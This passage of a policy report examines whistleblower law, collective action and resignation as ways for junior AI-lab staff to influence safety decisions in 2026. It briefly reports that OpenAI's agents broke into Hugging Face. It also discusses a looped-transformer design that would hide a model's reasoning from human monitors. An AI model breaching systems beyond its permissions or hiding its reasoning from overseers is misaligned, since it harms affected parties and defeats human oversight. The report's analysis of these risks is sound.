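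She needs only reasonable cause for her belief about the danger, even if it turns out to be wrong. But her test can show that the exploit works without showing whether it would cause $400 million or $2 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting, and it probably will, especially those who would need a lawyer to tell them whether they were protected.

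### What happens after a report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who takes such a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. This part of the law, also on FindLaw, doesn't mention journalists or the public, so an employee who goes to a newspaper has no explicit protection under SB 53, even if the danger is imminent. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

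Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A covered employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose the kind of danger SB 53 specifies or that the company has violated the law. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

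For junior staff, the quarterly rule may be the most useful part of SB 53. Under it, a qualifying concern must go to the directors even if every manager in between would prefer to drop it. OpenAI's safety framework gives a researcher no right to make the board consider her objection.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported concern has used the channel properly, but may have no claim under this part of the law if the company identifies and punishes her. The law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her, which won't be hard if only four people saw the test result. It also requires the process to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the term, so a company could presumably have its own lawyers run the process,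 as OpenAI has.

If the company does fire her, the rules of proof favour her. She must first show, to the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

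A lawsuit can take years, so an employee who sues over retaliation can also ask the court for a temporary order against it. The court must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees when deciding whether to grant the order. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, but the company can still discipline her for something unrelated. If she wins her case, the court can make the company pay her legal fees, and she can also seek damages.

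Official penalties add little to this. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. Any serious deterrent therefore has to come from employees willing to sue.

### Was SB 53 watered down?

Critics think California's law gives whistleblowers too little protection. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law defines a covered employee narrowly and lacks a proper time limit for claims and proper remedies. The objection about remedies goes too far, because the law has rules on court orders, legal fees and proof. The Institute for Law & AI considers the whistleblower provisions a partial success. Its most telling comparison is with New York's existing law, which can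 protect a warning about significant harm to even one person.

Sayidali and colleagues also criticize the catastrophic threshold, but they wrongly describe it as applying to all safety disclosures. An employee who reports a violation of SB 53 doesn't have to meet it.

The bill's history partly supports the charge. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill on frontier models, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report formed the basis for SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

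The defenders answer that this was deliberate. According to the same analysis, the bill relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. The bill also had broad support and, unlike SB 1047, became law. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic among its supporters, while two industry associations opposed it and three more opposed it unless it was amended.

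Transparency is a reasonable defence of the light duties on companies, but it doesn't explain why the law covers only a narrow class of employees. A state that relies on disclosure should presumably enable more people to provide information.

A better defence of the definition is that the people who manage these risks will make better-informed reports, which the Institute for Law & AI counts as an advantage. But the "reasonable cause" requirement already screens out uninformed reports, and the first person to notice a problem may be a contractor or an engineer who works on something else.

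### Europe, New York and Congress

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site on AI risk, these protections start in August 2026. The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors and relatives of the person reporting. The Institute for Law & AI thinks covering relatives would help in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But the directive deals with breaches of EU law, so it does little to protect people who report dangers that aren't yet illegal.

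New York's RAISE Act, which puts safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It appears to leave protection against retaliation to the state's existing whistleblower law, which already covers contractors and warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The RAISE Act's new duties should also give New York employees more violations to report.

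The federal proposal is the most ambitious of the three, but it isn't law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate sent it to its health and labour committee. Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chair in support. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

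| | EU rules on reporting AI Act breaches | New York: RAISE Act and existing whistleblower law | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Protections date from August 2026 | RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027; the existing law already applies | A bill; still pending in early November |
| Who has protection | Employees and contractors, with some cover for relatives | Employees and contractors | Current and former employees; accounts differ on contractors |
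| Violations of the law | Yes, breaches of the AI Act | Yes | Yes, federal law on AI |
| Dangers that break no law | Generally no | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes, if substantial and specific, including dangers to national security |
| Who may receive a report | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | A supervisor or a public body | Congress, the Justice Department or the worker's own manager |

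The Legal 500 includes contractors under the federal whistleblower bill, but Sayidali and colleagues suggest that only a later version covers them. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Because Congress has to pass the defence bill, attaching the proposal to it probably gives the proposal its best chance. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. If the whistleblower bill does not pass, either on its own or as part of another bill, before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities.

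Under the federal bill, an employee who won a retaliation case could get her job back and receive double the pay she had lost, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from making staff agree in advance to private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of public view. It offers no financial reward for reporting.

### A report that nobody has to act on

Suppose SB 53 works exactly as intended. The researcher qualifies as a covered employee, her belief is reasonable, and she writes to the attorney general that OpenAI should move all work on the dangerous model to isolated machines. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken a law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change what they do.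 No federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks either. The company can't lawfully punish her for the letter, but it can decline to move the work.

SB 53 requires an anonymous internal reporting process, monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern, and quarterly reports to the directors. It doesn't require the directors to vote on the concern or give the employee a right to appeal. If the company tells her every month that it has looked into the matter and is going ahead, it has probably met its duty to keep her informed.

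The European, New York and federal measures protect a person who makes a report, but none of them gives her a right to have her proposal adopted. The federal bill perhaps comes closest. According to The Legal 500, the violations that staff could report under it include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. Even then, someone else would have to decide which response was appropriate and make the company carry it out.

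The problem is worst for the risks that prompted the "Right to Warn" letter, because they can arise without a company breaking any rule that an agency may be able to enforce. A new law can protect someone who warns about such a risk, but the official who receives the warning may have no power to act on it. Extending whistleblower protection to dangers that are legal therefore solves only part of the problem unless governments also give someone the authority to respond.

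A right to report can still help a proposal. If a manager doesn't pass on a warning, a channel to the directors puts it in front of people who could act on it, which is part of what a senior sponsor does. This also creates a record that the directors received the warning, which probably makes it harder to ignore. But the channel doesn't provide anyone to argue for the proposal or find the staff and computing power to carry it out.

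Outsiders cannot tell how often this is enough. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies* compares OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and finds that none publishes the outcomes of its whistleblowing system.

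## The view that staff gain influence by acting together

A company takes a bigger risk by ignoring a warning from many of the people building its next model than by ignoring the same warning from one researcher, because some of the group might stop work or leave for a competitor. Supporters of collective action want junior staff to use that risk as leverage. Employees acting together still can't approve or reject a release, but they may be able to make a bad decision too risky for the company.

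### Few people can do the work

The argument starts from the scarcity of skilled AI researchers. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade writes that an ordinary technology company can choose among thousands of people for most jobs, but an AI developer can't. An AI technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but the training takes years, so a company that loses its best researchers can't quickly replace them.

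The essay dates from about early 2025, when standout researchers could earn $5 million a year or more. Curi (2026) reported for Axios, in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that competition for them later drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much influence employees can have when they act together. After the board fired Sam Altman, most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within days he was chief executive again. But the staff wanted their boss back, they had an offer of jobs at Microsoft, and many owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. Staff who made a safety demand that delayed a product would be opposing their boss and perhaps their own financial interests.

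The investor admits that this power has limits, since executives still control the budgets for training runs. Some people have resigned because they had too little effect on their company's direction, but others will take their place, often with similar ideas.

The staff's bargaining power may not last. Lovely points out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that AI researchers are trying to automate their own work and will lose their leverage if they succeed. This is a reason to act soon and to ask for things that would outlast that leverage, such as a contract with an outside auditor, rather than promises that only the threat of a walkout can enforce.

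### A union in all but name

Scott Alexander turned the argument into a practical proposal in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published in November 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He writes mainly for worried employees who want to stay and fight, rather than those who want to quit in protest, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September.

Alexander prefers an informal group to an official union, which he doesn't expect staff to form. The group could call itself the "OpenAI Research Council" if "union" sounded too hostile. He argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it. To form an official union, staff would normally have to win a secret ballot. The company would then have to bargain in good faith, but it wouldn't have to agree to anything, and Alexander thinks the law would leave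 an official union less room to campaign on issues outside the workplace.

A group like this could challenge unfair dismissals. It could also hold companies to the promises they made in September 2026, for instance by setting a deadline for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Alexander would like staff to demand figures on how a company divides its computing power and how fast it is automating its own research.

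Alexander suggests that an independent group of employees could also help at companies whose staff already trust the leadership. An executive may sincerely promise to stop at a certain level of danger, but outsiders have little reason to believe her if nobody inside can hold her to it. He thinks the promise would be more credible if the group were ready to investigate and protest. An executive who wanted to be believed might therefore welcome the group, and staff who began without a sponsor could gain one.

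He also imagines staff at rival companies working together. In his example, OpenAI tells its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a model that runs the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. This would reduce monitorability, the extent to which humans can follow what a model is doing and why. The researchers refuse. Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first, so they call their counterparts at Anthropic, who agree to strike if their own company tries it. Neither company then has to fear that the other will build one first. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still go ahead, but he thinks an agreement between two leading companies would give the rest of the industry, or a government, a starting point.

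### What American labour law protects

The proposal relies on the legal protection of "concerted activity", joint action by workers over their working conditions. Alexander describes this as two or more workers doing almost anything that looks like labour activism. This description is roughly right about the number of workers but defines the purpose too broadly.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer broke the law by firing seven workers without a union who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. A single employee can also be protected if she speaks for her colleagues or is trying to get them to act with her. Two OpenAI researchers who jointly complain about how the company disciplines staff are therefore probably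 protected, even if they haven't formed an organization.

However, the activity has to concern their interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read this requirement fairly broadly and protected a union newsletter about the minimum wage and other political questions, but it warned that the connection to employees' interests can become too weak for the activity to be protected. In 2004, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, found that nursing-home staff who reported dangerous heat to a state hotline were not protected, because they had acted for the residents rather than for themselves. A safety researcher who is worried about the public is in a similar position.

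Alexander argues that many safety demands are also workplace demands, and some of his examples are strong. Whistleblower protections limit how a company may punish its staff, and automated AI research threatens researchers' jobs. Staff could also present a demand for a larger safety team as a complaint about their workload. Outside audits of a model are harder to connect to working conditions. A demand not to build a dangerous model is probably the weakest case, although it may matter most to the people making it. Alexander accepts that staff could lose their protection if they struck over such a demand, but thinks companies would hesitate to fire them anyway.

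In his looped-transformer example, he doesn't mention that employees' protection also depends on how they protest. The board has long held that employees can't refuse one part of their work while they stay on the job and collect their pay. Researchers who declined to work on the new design but carried on with everything else could therefore lose their protection, even if their complaint was about working conditions. They would be safer if they all walked out.

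A company can also hire permanent replacements during a strike over working conditions. Strikers who offer to return without conditions generally keep a claim to suitable jobs when these open up, so Alexander isn't quite correct to say that the company can then fire them because their jobs are taken. The difference hardly matters to a researcher with savings and other offers, but it could matter a lot to someone whose visa depends on her job.

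The Act doesn't protect supervisors. Congress excluded them in 1947, soon after the Supreme Court ruled that foremen at the Packard car company could organise. Congress thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who managed workers for them. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight. The courts also exclude managers who shape company policy, and the Act excludes independent contractors.

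This causes trouble for team leads, most of whom count as junior in this report. A lead who assigns work may well be a supervisor in law, and the company could then fire her for joining the group. Her legal status depends on her actual duties, so a modest title wouldn't protect her. The experienced people whom colleagues would most naturally follow may therefore take the greatest legal risk.

Staff must also keep the group independent of their employer. The Brookings essay suggests formal bodies of workers to advise executives, like the works councils in other countries. In the United States, an employer breaks the law if it dominates or finances a body that negotiates with it on employees' behalf about working conditions. An executive who wanted to help could recognise the group or listen to it, but shouldn't set it up and pay for it.

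### Agreements between staff at rival companies

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so executives have a legal reason to be careful about slowing down together. AI developers feared that a joint pause could cause antitrust problems, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times republished in September 2026. Alexander hopes staff can make agreements that their employers can't.

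This view has some merit, since US law protects some collective action by workers. The Clayton Act of 1914 says that human labour "is not a commodity", and it doesn't treat workers' organisations as illegal conspiracies merely because their members act together. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a union keeps its exemption from antitrust law as long as it pursues its own interests and doesn't combine with groups outside the labour movement. A political motive doesn't automatically expose strikers to a court order. When dockworkers refused to load goods bound for the Soviet Union after its invasion of Afghanistan, the Court ruled in 1982 that labour law barred a federal judge from ordering them back to work while their contract dispute was pending.

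A union can lose the exemption if it combines with businesses to control a market. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), electricians in New York had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. The union lost its exemption for this, though it would probably have been safe acting alone.

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would have a respectable legal argument if they decided for themselves to strike over the automation of their jobs. Their position would be much worse if Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had quietly encouraged the strike so that both companies could slow down. Alexander recommends such agreements partly for cases where executives would like to slow down but can't. The plan is most useful to sympathetic executives, but any involvement by them increases its legal risk.

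Alexander recognises that his example may be borderline legal. He would welcome it anyway, because he thinks a court case might not end before AGI arrives and any penalties would be weak. This is a lot to ask of a junior employee, because businesses harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times their losses and she would have to find her own lawyer.

### The Coalition and the DeepMind union

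One group is already trying to organise staff across the industry. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff on social media in September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation. According to The Irish Times, it began as an informal side project. Its aims are better safeguards and a way for staff to hold a company to its safety promises. Mishkin encouraged people who kept their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

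By November, Alexander wrote, the Coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into different ways of organising. Its membership and its members' ranks are unknown, as is whether any serving executive supports it. There is no public record of a company changing a decision in response to it, but the group is only a few months old, so this is weak evidence about its prospects.

At Google DeepMind, workers in the UK voted to unionise in May 2026, which Lovely says was a first for a frontier AI company. They wanted to stop the company from supplying AI to armed forces. One told the Guardian that reports of a coming agreement with the US defence department had been a particular motive. Andrias writes in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that a month before the vote, more than 600 Google employees had asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified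 work for the Pentagon.

Google made the agreement anyway, allowing the Pentagon to use the company's AI in classified work for "any lawful use". The workers have so far failed to win the demand that mattered most to them.

Their vote didn't oblige Google to negotiate, either. A British employer can recognise a union voluntarily, and if it refuses, the union can apply to a public body for compulsory recognition. Compulsory bargaining normally covers only pay, hours and holidays, and a lawful strike has to be mainly about employment matters such as working conditions. The union could therefore win recognition without gaining a right to discuss military contracts. It is unknown whether Google has recognised the union or how senior the voters were. Google's parent company, Alphabet, didn't respond to Bansal's request for comment for *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*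 (2026).

Google's staff had done better in 2018, when they campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They circulated an open letter and asked awkward questions at company meetings, and Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. Andrias considers this a clear success, but it may have been unusual even then. Emily Mazo, a researcher at Columbia University who studies collective action in technology companies, told Bansal that most workers who protested over social issues in those years faced retaliation or got no response.

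Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026. Other companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, reached similar agreements with the Pentagon, so a refusal would have left the work to Google's competitors.

### The OpenAI president's donations

Employees had more success with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against AI regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Brockman had given half the money when staff objections became a serious problem for the company.

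*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) tells the story from internal Slack messages. On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave employees a preview of a blog post about AI policy. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, summarizing the story in *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026), reports that the messages also show widespread anger among engineers and researchers about OpenAI president Brockman's support for the group.

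Staff warned managers that the donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic. This is an example of the argument from scarcity. Employees could point to a harm that Brockman would care about even if they didn't persuade him that AI regulation was good.

By the end of September, he had cancelled the remaining $25 million. He said he regretted that the group's activities had reflected badly on OpenAI, and management acknowledged the damage to the company's reputation. The objectors were engineers and researchers, but their exact ranks are unknown, and it is unclear whether another executive privately supported them.

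This is good evidence that staff can change an executive's mind, because they had complained directly to the company and Brockman's stated reason matches their complaint. But the decision was easy to reverse. The group kept the first $25 million, and cancelling a donation didn't delay a model or use any computing power. Employees who want to stop a training run are asking the company to give up much more.

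Staff may also have influenced OpenAI's policy positions. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that the company debates a lot internally, but that its positions ultimately depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast it is advancing. Each side has a reason to prefer its own account, since the employees would like credit for the change and the company wouldn't want to suggest that its staff can dictate policy. Both accounts could also be true, because researchers are usually the first to see what a new model can do and may have told the executives.

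### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing companies jointly asked the US government, in a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They wanted both rules and technical tools, such as ways to check whether a company had slowed down. They didn't yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

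A copy of the letter's public list from the day of publication, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 1,134 signatures and breaks them down by employer. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the same total. The last column of the table uses a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. His count appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's (thezvi) blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

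| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share of all signatures | Approximate share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not calculated |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not calculated |

The figure for Google is probably too high for DeepMind alone, because Trask counted signatures from the whole of Google but seems to have divided them by DeepMind's headcount. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees hadn't signed, though some may not have heard about the letter in time, so they didn't necessarily disagree with it. The total number of signatures reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison.

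Rank is harder to measure, because many people gave only their employer. Among the first 50 names, 18 have a title such as chief executive, chief scientist, co-founder, vice president, director or head of a department, and none of the next 50 does. The first person with an ordinary research title is thirteenth. The names further down include hundreds of researchers and engineers, a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

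A signatory's title can misrepresent their influence. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram, signed as a "Member of Technical Staff" at Anthropic, a title that many less prominent engineers also use. Jan Leike, a leading alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave no title. The great majority of signatories didn't claim an executive position, but the list doesn't show exactly how many lacked the power to stop a release.

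The list includes 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures, so almost a quarter of the signatories hid their identity from the public. They did so even though the letter criticised no particular company and some very senior people had signed it. Some may have feared their employer, but others may have wanted to avoid attention online.

The letter had strong sponsors. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it publicly. It is therefore poor evidence that junior staff can overcome resistance from executives. The signatories also made their request to the government rather than to their employers, so the companies could agree without changing their plans.

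Junior signatures still made the warning more credible. A chief executive who warns about his own technology may only be trying to impress investors or keep out smaller competitors. That suspicion is less convincing when hundreds of engineers give the same warning, although many of them own shares too. The public list of signatures also showed employees how many colleagues shared their concern. An engineer who thought she was the only worried person on her team could look there for others, and knowing who they are makes later joint action easier.

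The letter's wording helped to attract so many people. thezvi notes that somebody could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come, or accepting any particular view of the danger. This also made the letter vaguer. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that it understated the threat. The letter would have been little help to a junior employee who wanted a specific safeguard at her own company.

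### Whose leverage is it?

Curi credits "a small cadre of elite AI researchers" with extraordinary influence. Her article is about researchers whom companies compete to hire and who can criticise company policy in public with unusual freedom. Many of them probably count as junior in this report, but they have status that an ordinary tester lacks.

In an invented example, a company loses $5 million for every day that a new model is late. If the 12 engineers who run its training system walk out, replacing them delays the model by 60 days, which costs $300 million. If 12 safety testers walk out, colleagues can take over their work after a delay of four days, which costs $20 million. Each group demands a safeguard that would cost $50 million. If the company considers only the money, it will give in to the engineers and refuse the testers.

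The testers are in a stronger position if the engineers support them, or if the company can't release a model without the testers' work. At OpenAI, a walkout could delay the Capabilities Report that certain releases need, unless someone else could write it. But if safety staff strike, training might continue while nobody checks the model. Safety researchers therefore need the support of the people who build models more than those people need theirs.

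Other technology workers have had mixed results without this kind of leverage. At Meta, more than 1,600 people signed a petition against a programme that records employees' computer use to train AI. Bansal reports that the company then allowed employees to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. At Oracle, more than 600 laid-off workers, who no longer had any work to withhold, jointly asked for better severance pay. Oracle told them it would accept only individual letters, and when they sent those, nothing happened.

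Large numbers evidently don't guarantee much. Oracle's former staff got nothing, while Brockman cancelled $25 million after complaints from a group of unknown size whose members OpenAI was afraid to lose. The comparison is rough because the workers wanted different things, but it fits the argument from scarcity. That argument seems to apply less and less to ordinary technology workers. Mazo says that layoffs since late 2022 and the prospect of automated programming have made them feel much less secure than five or ten years ago.

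Replaceable staff can still use some of the same methods. Several of them can ask the same question at a company meeting so that no one stands out, or they can collect evidence that a well-known colleague is willing to present. They can also warn that a decision will make it harder to recruit the people the company wants most. That warning worked on Brockman, and it can be true even when the person giving it is easy to replace.

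Junior staff need legal protection more than elite researchers do. Alexander says his proposal doesn't depend mainly on legal protection, because companies are already reluctant to fire people who are so hard to replace. An ordinary tester is easier to replace and has to rely mainly on the law, so she has good reason to stick to demands that clearly concern working conditions, even if these aren't the ones she cares about most. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 shows that even sought-after staff can be dismissed.

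### Incidents and political pressure

The executives might have changed course without pressure from staff. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach itself probably showed him that something was wrong, without a petition from staff.

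The government was also intervening. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Public hostility to AI was growing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape the rules in their favour. On this account, OpenAI supported the Illinois and California bills because it expected something worse otherwise.

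Timing helps a little in separating the explanations. The Hugging Face attack is enough to explain why OpenAI paused training that summer. It explains the anger over Brockman's donations less well, because that dispute was about politics. But Brockman withdrew the money only after months of bad publicity for the industry, which may have made the employees' warnings about OpenAI's reputation more convincing.

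The effect of staff pressure in September is harder to judge. The Irish Times reports that after Coxon resigned, employees at several companies urged top executives to pause development. In the same week, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its competitors, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Staff may have pushed them into it, but both were already moving in that direction before the resignation. Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Altman had said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace itself.

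The most useful comparison is between Google and OpenAI. Google's employees failed to get the company to refuse an agreement that the US government wanted and competitors were willing to make. OpenAI's employees wanted their president to stop paying for a campaign that was becoming an embarrassment, and they won. These cases suggest that staff have the best chance when outside pressure is pushing executives the same way, but two cases aren't enough to prove it, especially as a military contract is worth far more to a company than a political donation.

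## The view that junior insiders can change little and should leave

OpenAI's staff got their president to cancel a donation, but the company kept training more capable models. Some critics think this training is the main danger and that small victories inside a company don't justify helping with it. They advise safety researchers to turn down jobs at AI developers or quit the ones they have.

### Three doubts about staying to sound the alarm

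Several software engineers have asked Joe Rogero whether they should work at an AI developer, and he always says no. These companies mainly produce research that makes models more capable, and he thinks none of them is on track to control a system smarter than people. He credits their safety teams with some landmark work, but he thinks most safety work inside a developer helps the company keep going or gives it an excuse to. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It gave researchers some control over what models say and made chatbots easier to sell.

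Rogero has some sympathy for the idea that worried people should stay at AI developers so that somebody can sound the alarm, but he has three doubts about it.

Rogero expects senior staff to be the ones who know enough to give a warning. He thinks companies fear leaks, so they will probably keep the most important information for senior researchers and restrict it further as the stakes rise. Some worried employees already say privately that they would speak out, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do. Anthropic's current practice doesn't fit this prediction well, since all staff with regular clearance receive at least a lightly redacted Risk Report. But the company could change that policy, and Rogero is mostly worried about a later and more dangerous stage.

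He also thinks an insider gets only one chance to raise the alarm. The law might stop a company from firing a whistleblower, but her managers can still move her away from sensitive research. She therefore has to save her warning for when it will matter most, and may wait too long. This applies more to public warnings than to private ones. An employee who uses an anonymous internal channel can report several concerns, at least until someone identifies her.

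Finally, a warning needs clear evidence, and Rogero doubts that a single obvious moment of danger will provide it. He thinks there is already plenty of evidence of recklessness for anyone able to recognise it. An insider can't easily tell what more a politician would need to see, and a test result that terrifies the insider may mean little to anyone outside the field.

Rogero is blunter about trying to steer a company from within. He says an employee would have to reach a position of influence without adopting the company's outlook, then push against its commercial incentives and survive the backlash. He thinks people have already tried this and lost. He would rather employees worked on policy or joined an outside research group, partly because he finds many policymakers more worried in private than they appear in public.

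### What the company gains from its safety staff

Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (written no later than August 2024) that safety researchers can do harm by taking jobs at these labs. He doesn't expect them to catch up with the engineers who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also argues that the researchers' methods for inspecting and controlling models help the company build products.

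Managers can also tell a safety researcher to do development work she never signed up for, and she must then obey or risk dismissal. Ellen's only specific example is a third-hand rumour that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on Gemini, and he said that he couldn't confirm it. Employers clearly have this power, but the rumour doesn't show how often they use it on safety staff.

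His argument about credibility doesn't depend on anyone changing the researcher's job. A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic people for its other teams, lobby politicians and win customers. Even a researcher who criticises the company in every meeting adds to this impression by working there. When staff put pressure on OpenAI's president, they warned that a damaged reputation would send talented people to competitors, which gives Ellen some support.

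Ellen wants a collective response. He asked 80,000 Hours, which lists jobs at AI developers, to stop recommending those jobs. His aim was for a whole community to see that something was wrong. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that working at a developer could be the best step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue for leaving often treat three claims as one: that insiders have no effect, that the help they give the company outweighs their effect, and that working there changes their judgement. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

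To show that junior insiders have no effect, critics would need a record of what junior staff proposed, who backed them and what the company did, including unpublicised failures. A single safeguard that junior staff got adopted without a sponsor would refute the claim. Rogero makes a narrower claim, that nobody joining now will be in a position to slow the development of superhuman AI. This could be true even if junior engineers regularly get cheap monitoring tools adopted. Refuting it would require an example of a junior newcomer who got a company to delay or stop a model.

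The claim that insiders do more harm than good can be true even if they have a large effect. In an invented example, a company's models have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and its safety team cuts this by a tenth, to 1.8%. But the team's reputation also helps the company hire people and build more dangerous models sooner. The team makes the world safer only if this raises the remaining risk by less than about 11%. A 15% increase would bring the total to about 2.07%, while a 5% increase would bring it to 1.89%.

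Ellen doesn't estimate either number. Evidence for his view would include researchers who joined a company because of its safety team, or lawmakers who dropped a rule because they trusted that team. A developer that disbands its safety team also provides a rough test. If it then hires and lobbies as easily as before, the team probably wasn't adding much to its credibility.

The claim about judgement is the hardest to test. Ellen thinks long hours among people on similar pay make it hard for staff to judge clearly, and Rogero cites Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who described such a pressure from experience. But people who join a developer may have been more optimistic to begin with, and the most worried may leave. A proper study would question the same people before they joined and again a few years later, and compare them with people who had turned down similar offers.

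### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wasn't safety staff. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He was junior in authority, though. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* calls him "relatively junior", and there is no public sign that an executive backed him. A former OpenAI colleague described him as a "normal researcher" in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, and he wasn't known for speaking out about safety.

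He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because Anthropic had a better reputation on safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. This is the kind of recruitment Ellen describes, since Anthropic's reputation brought it someone to make its models more capable.

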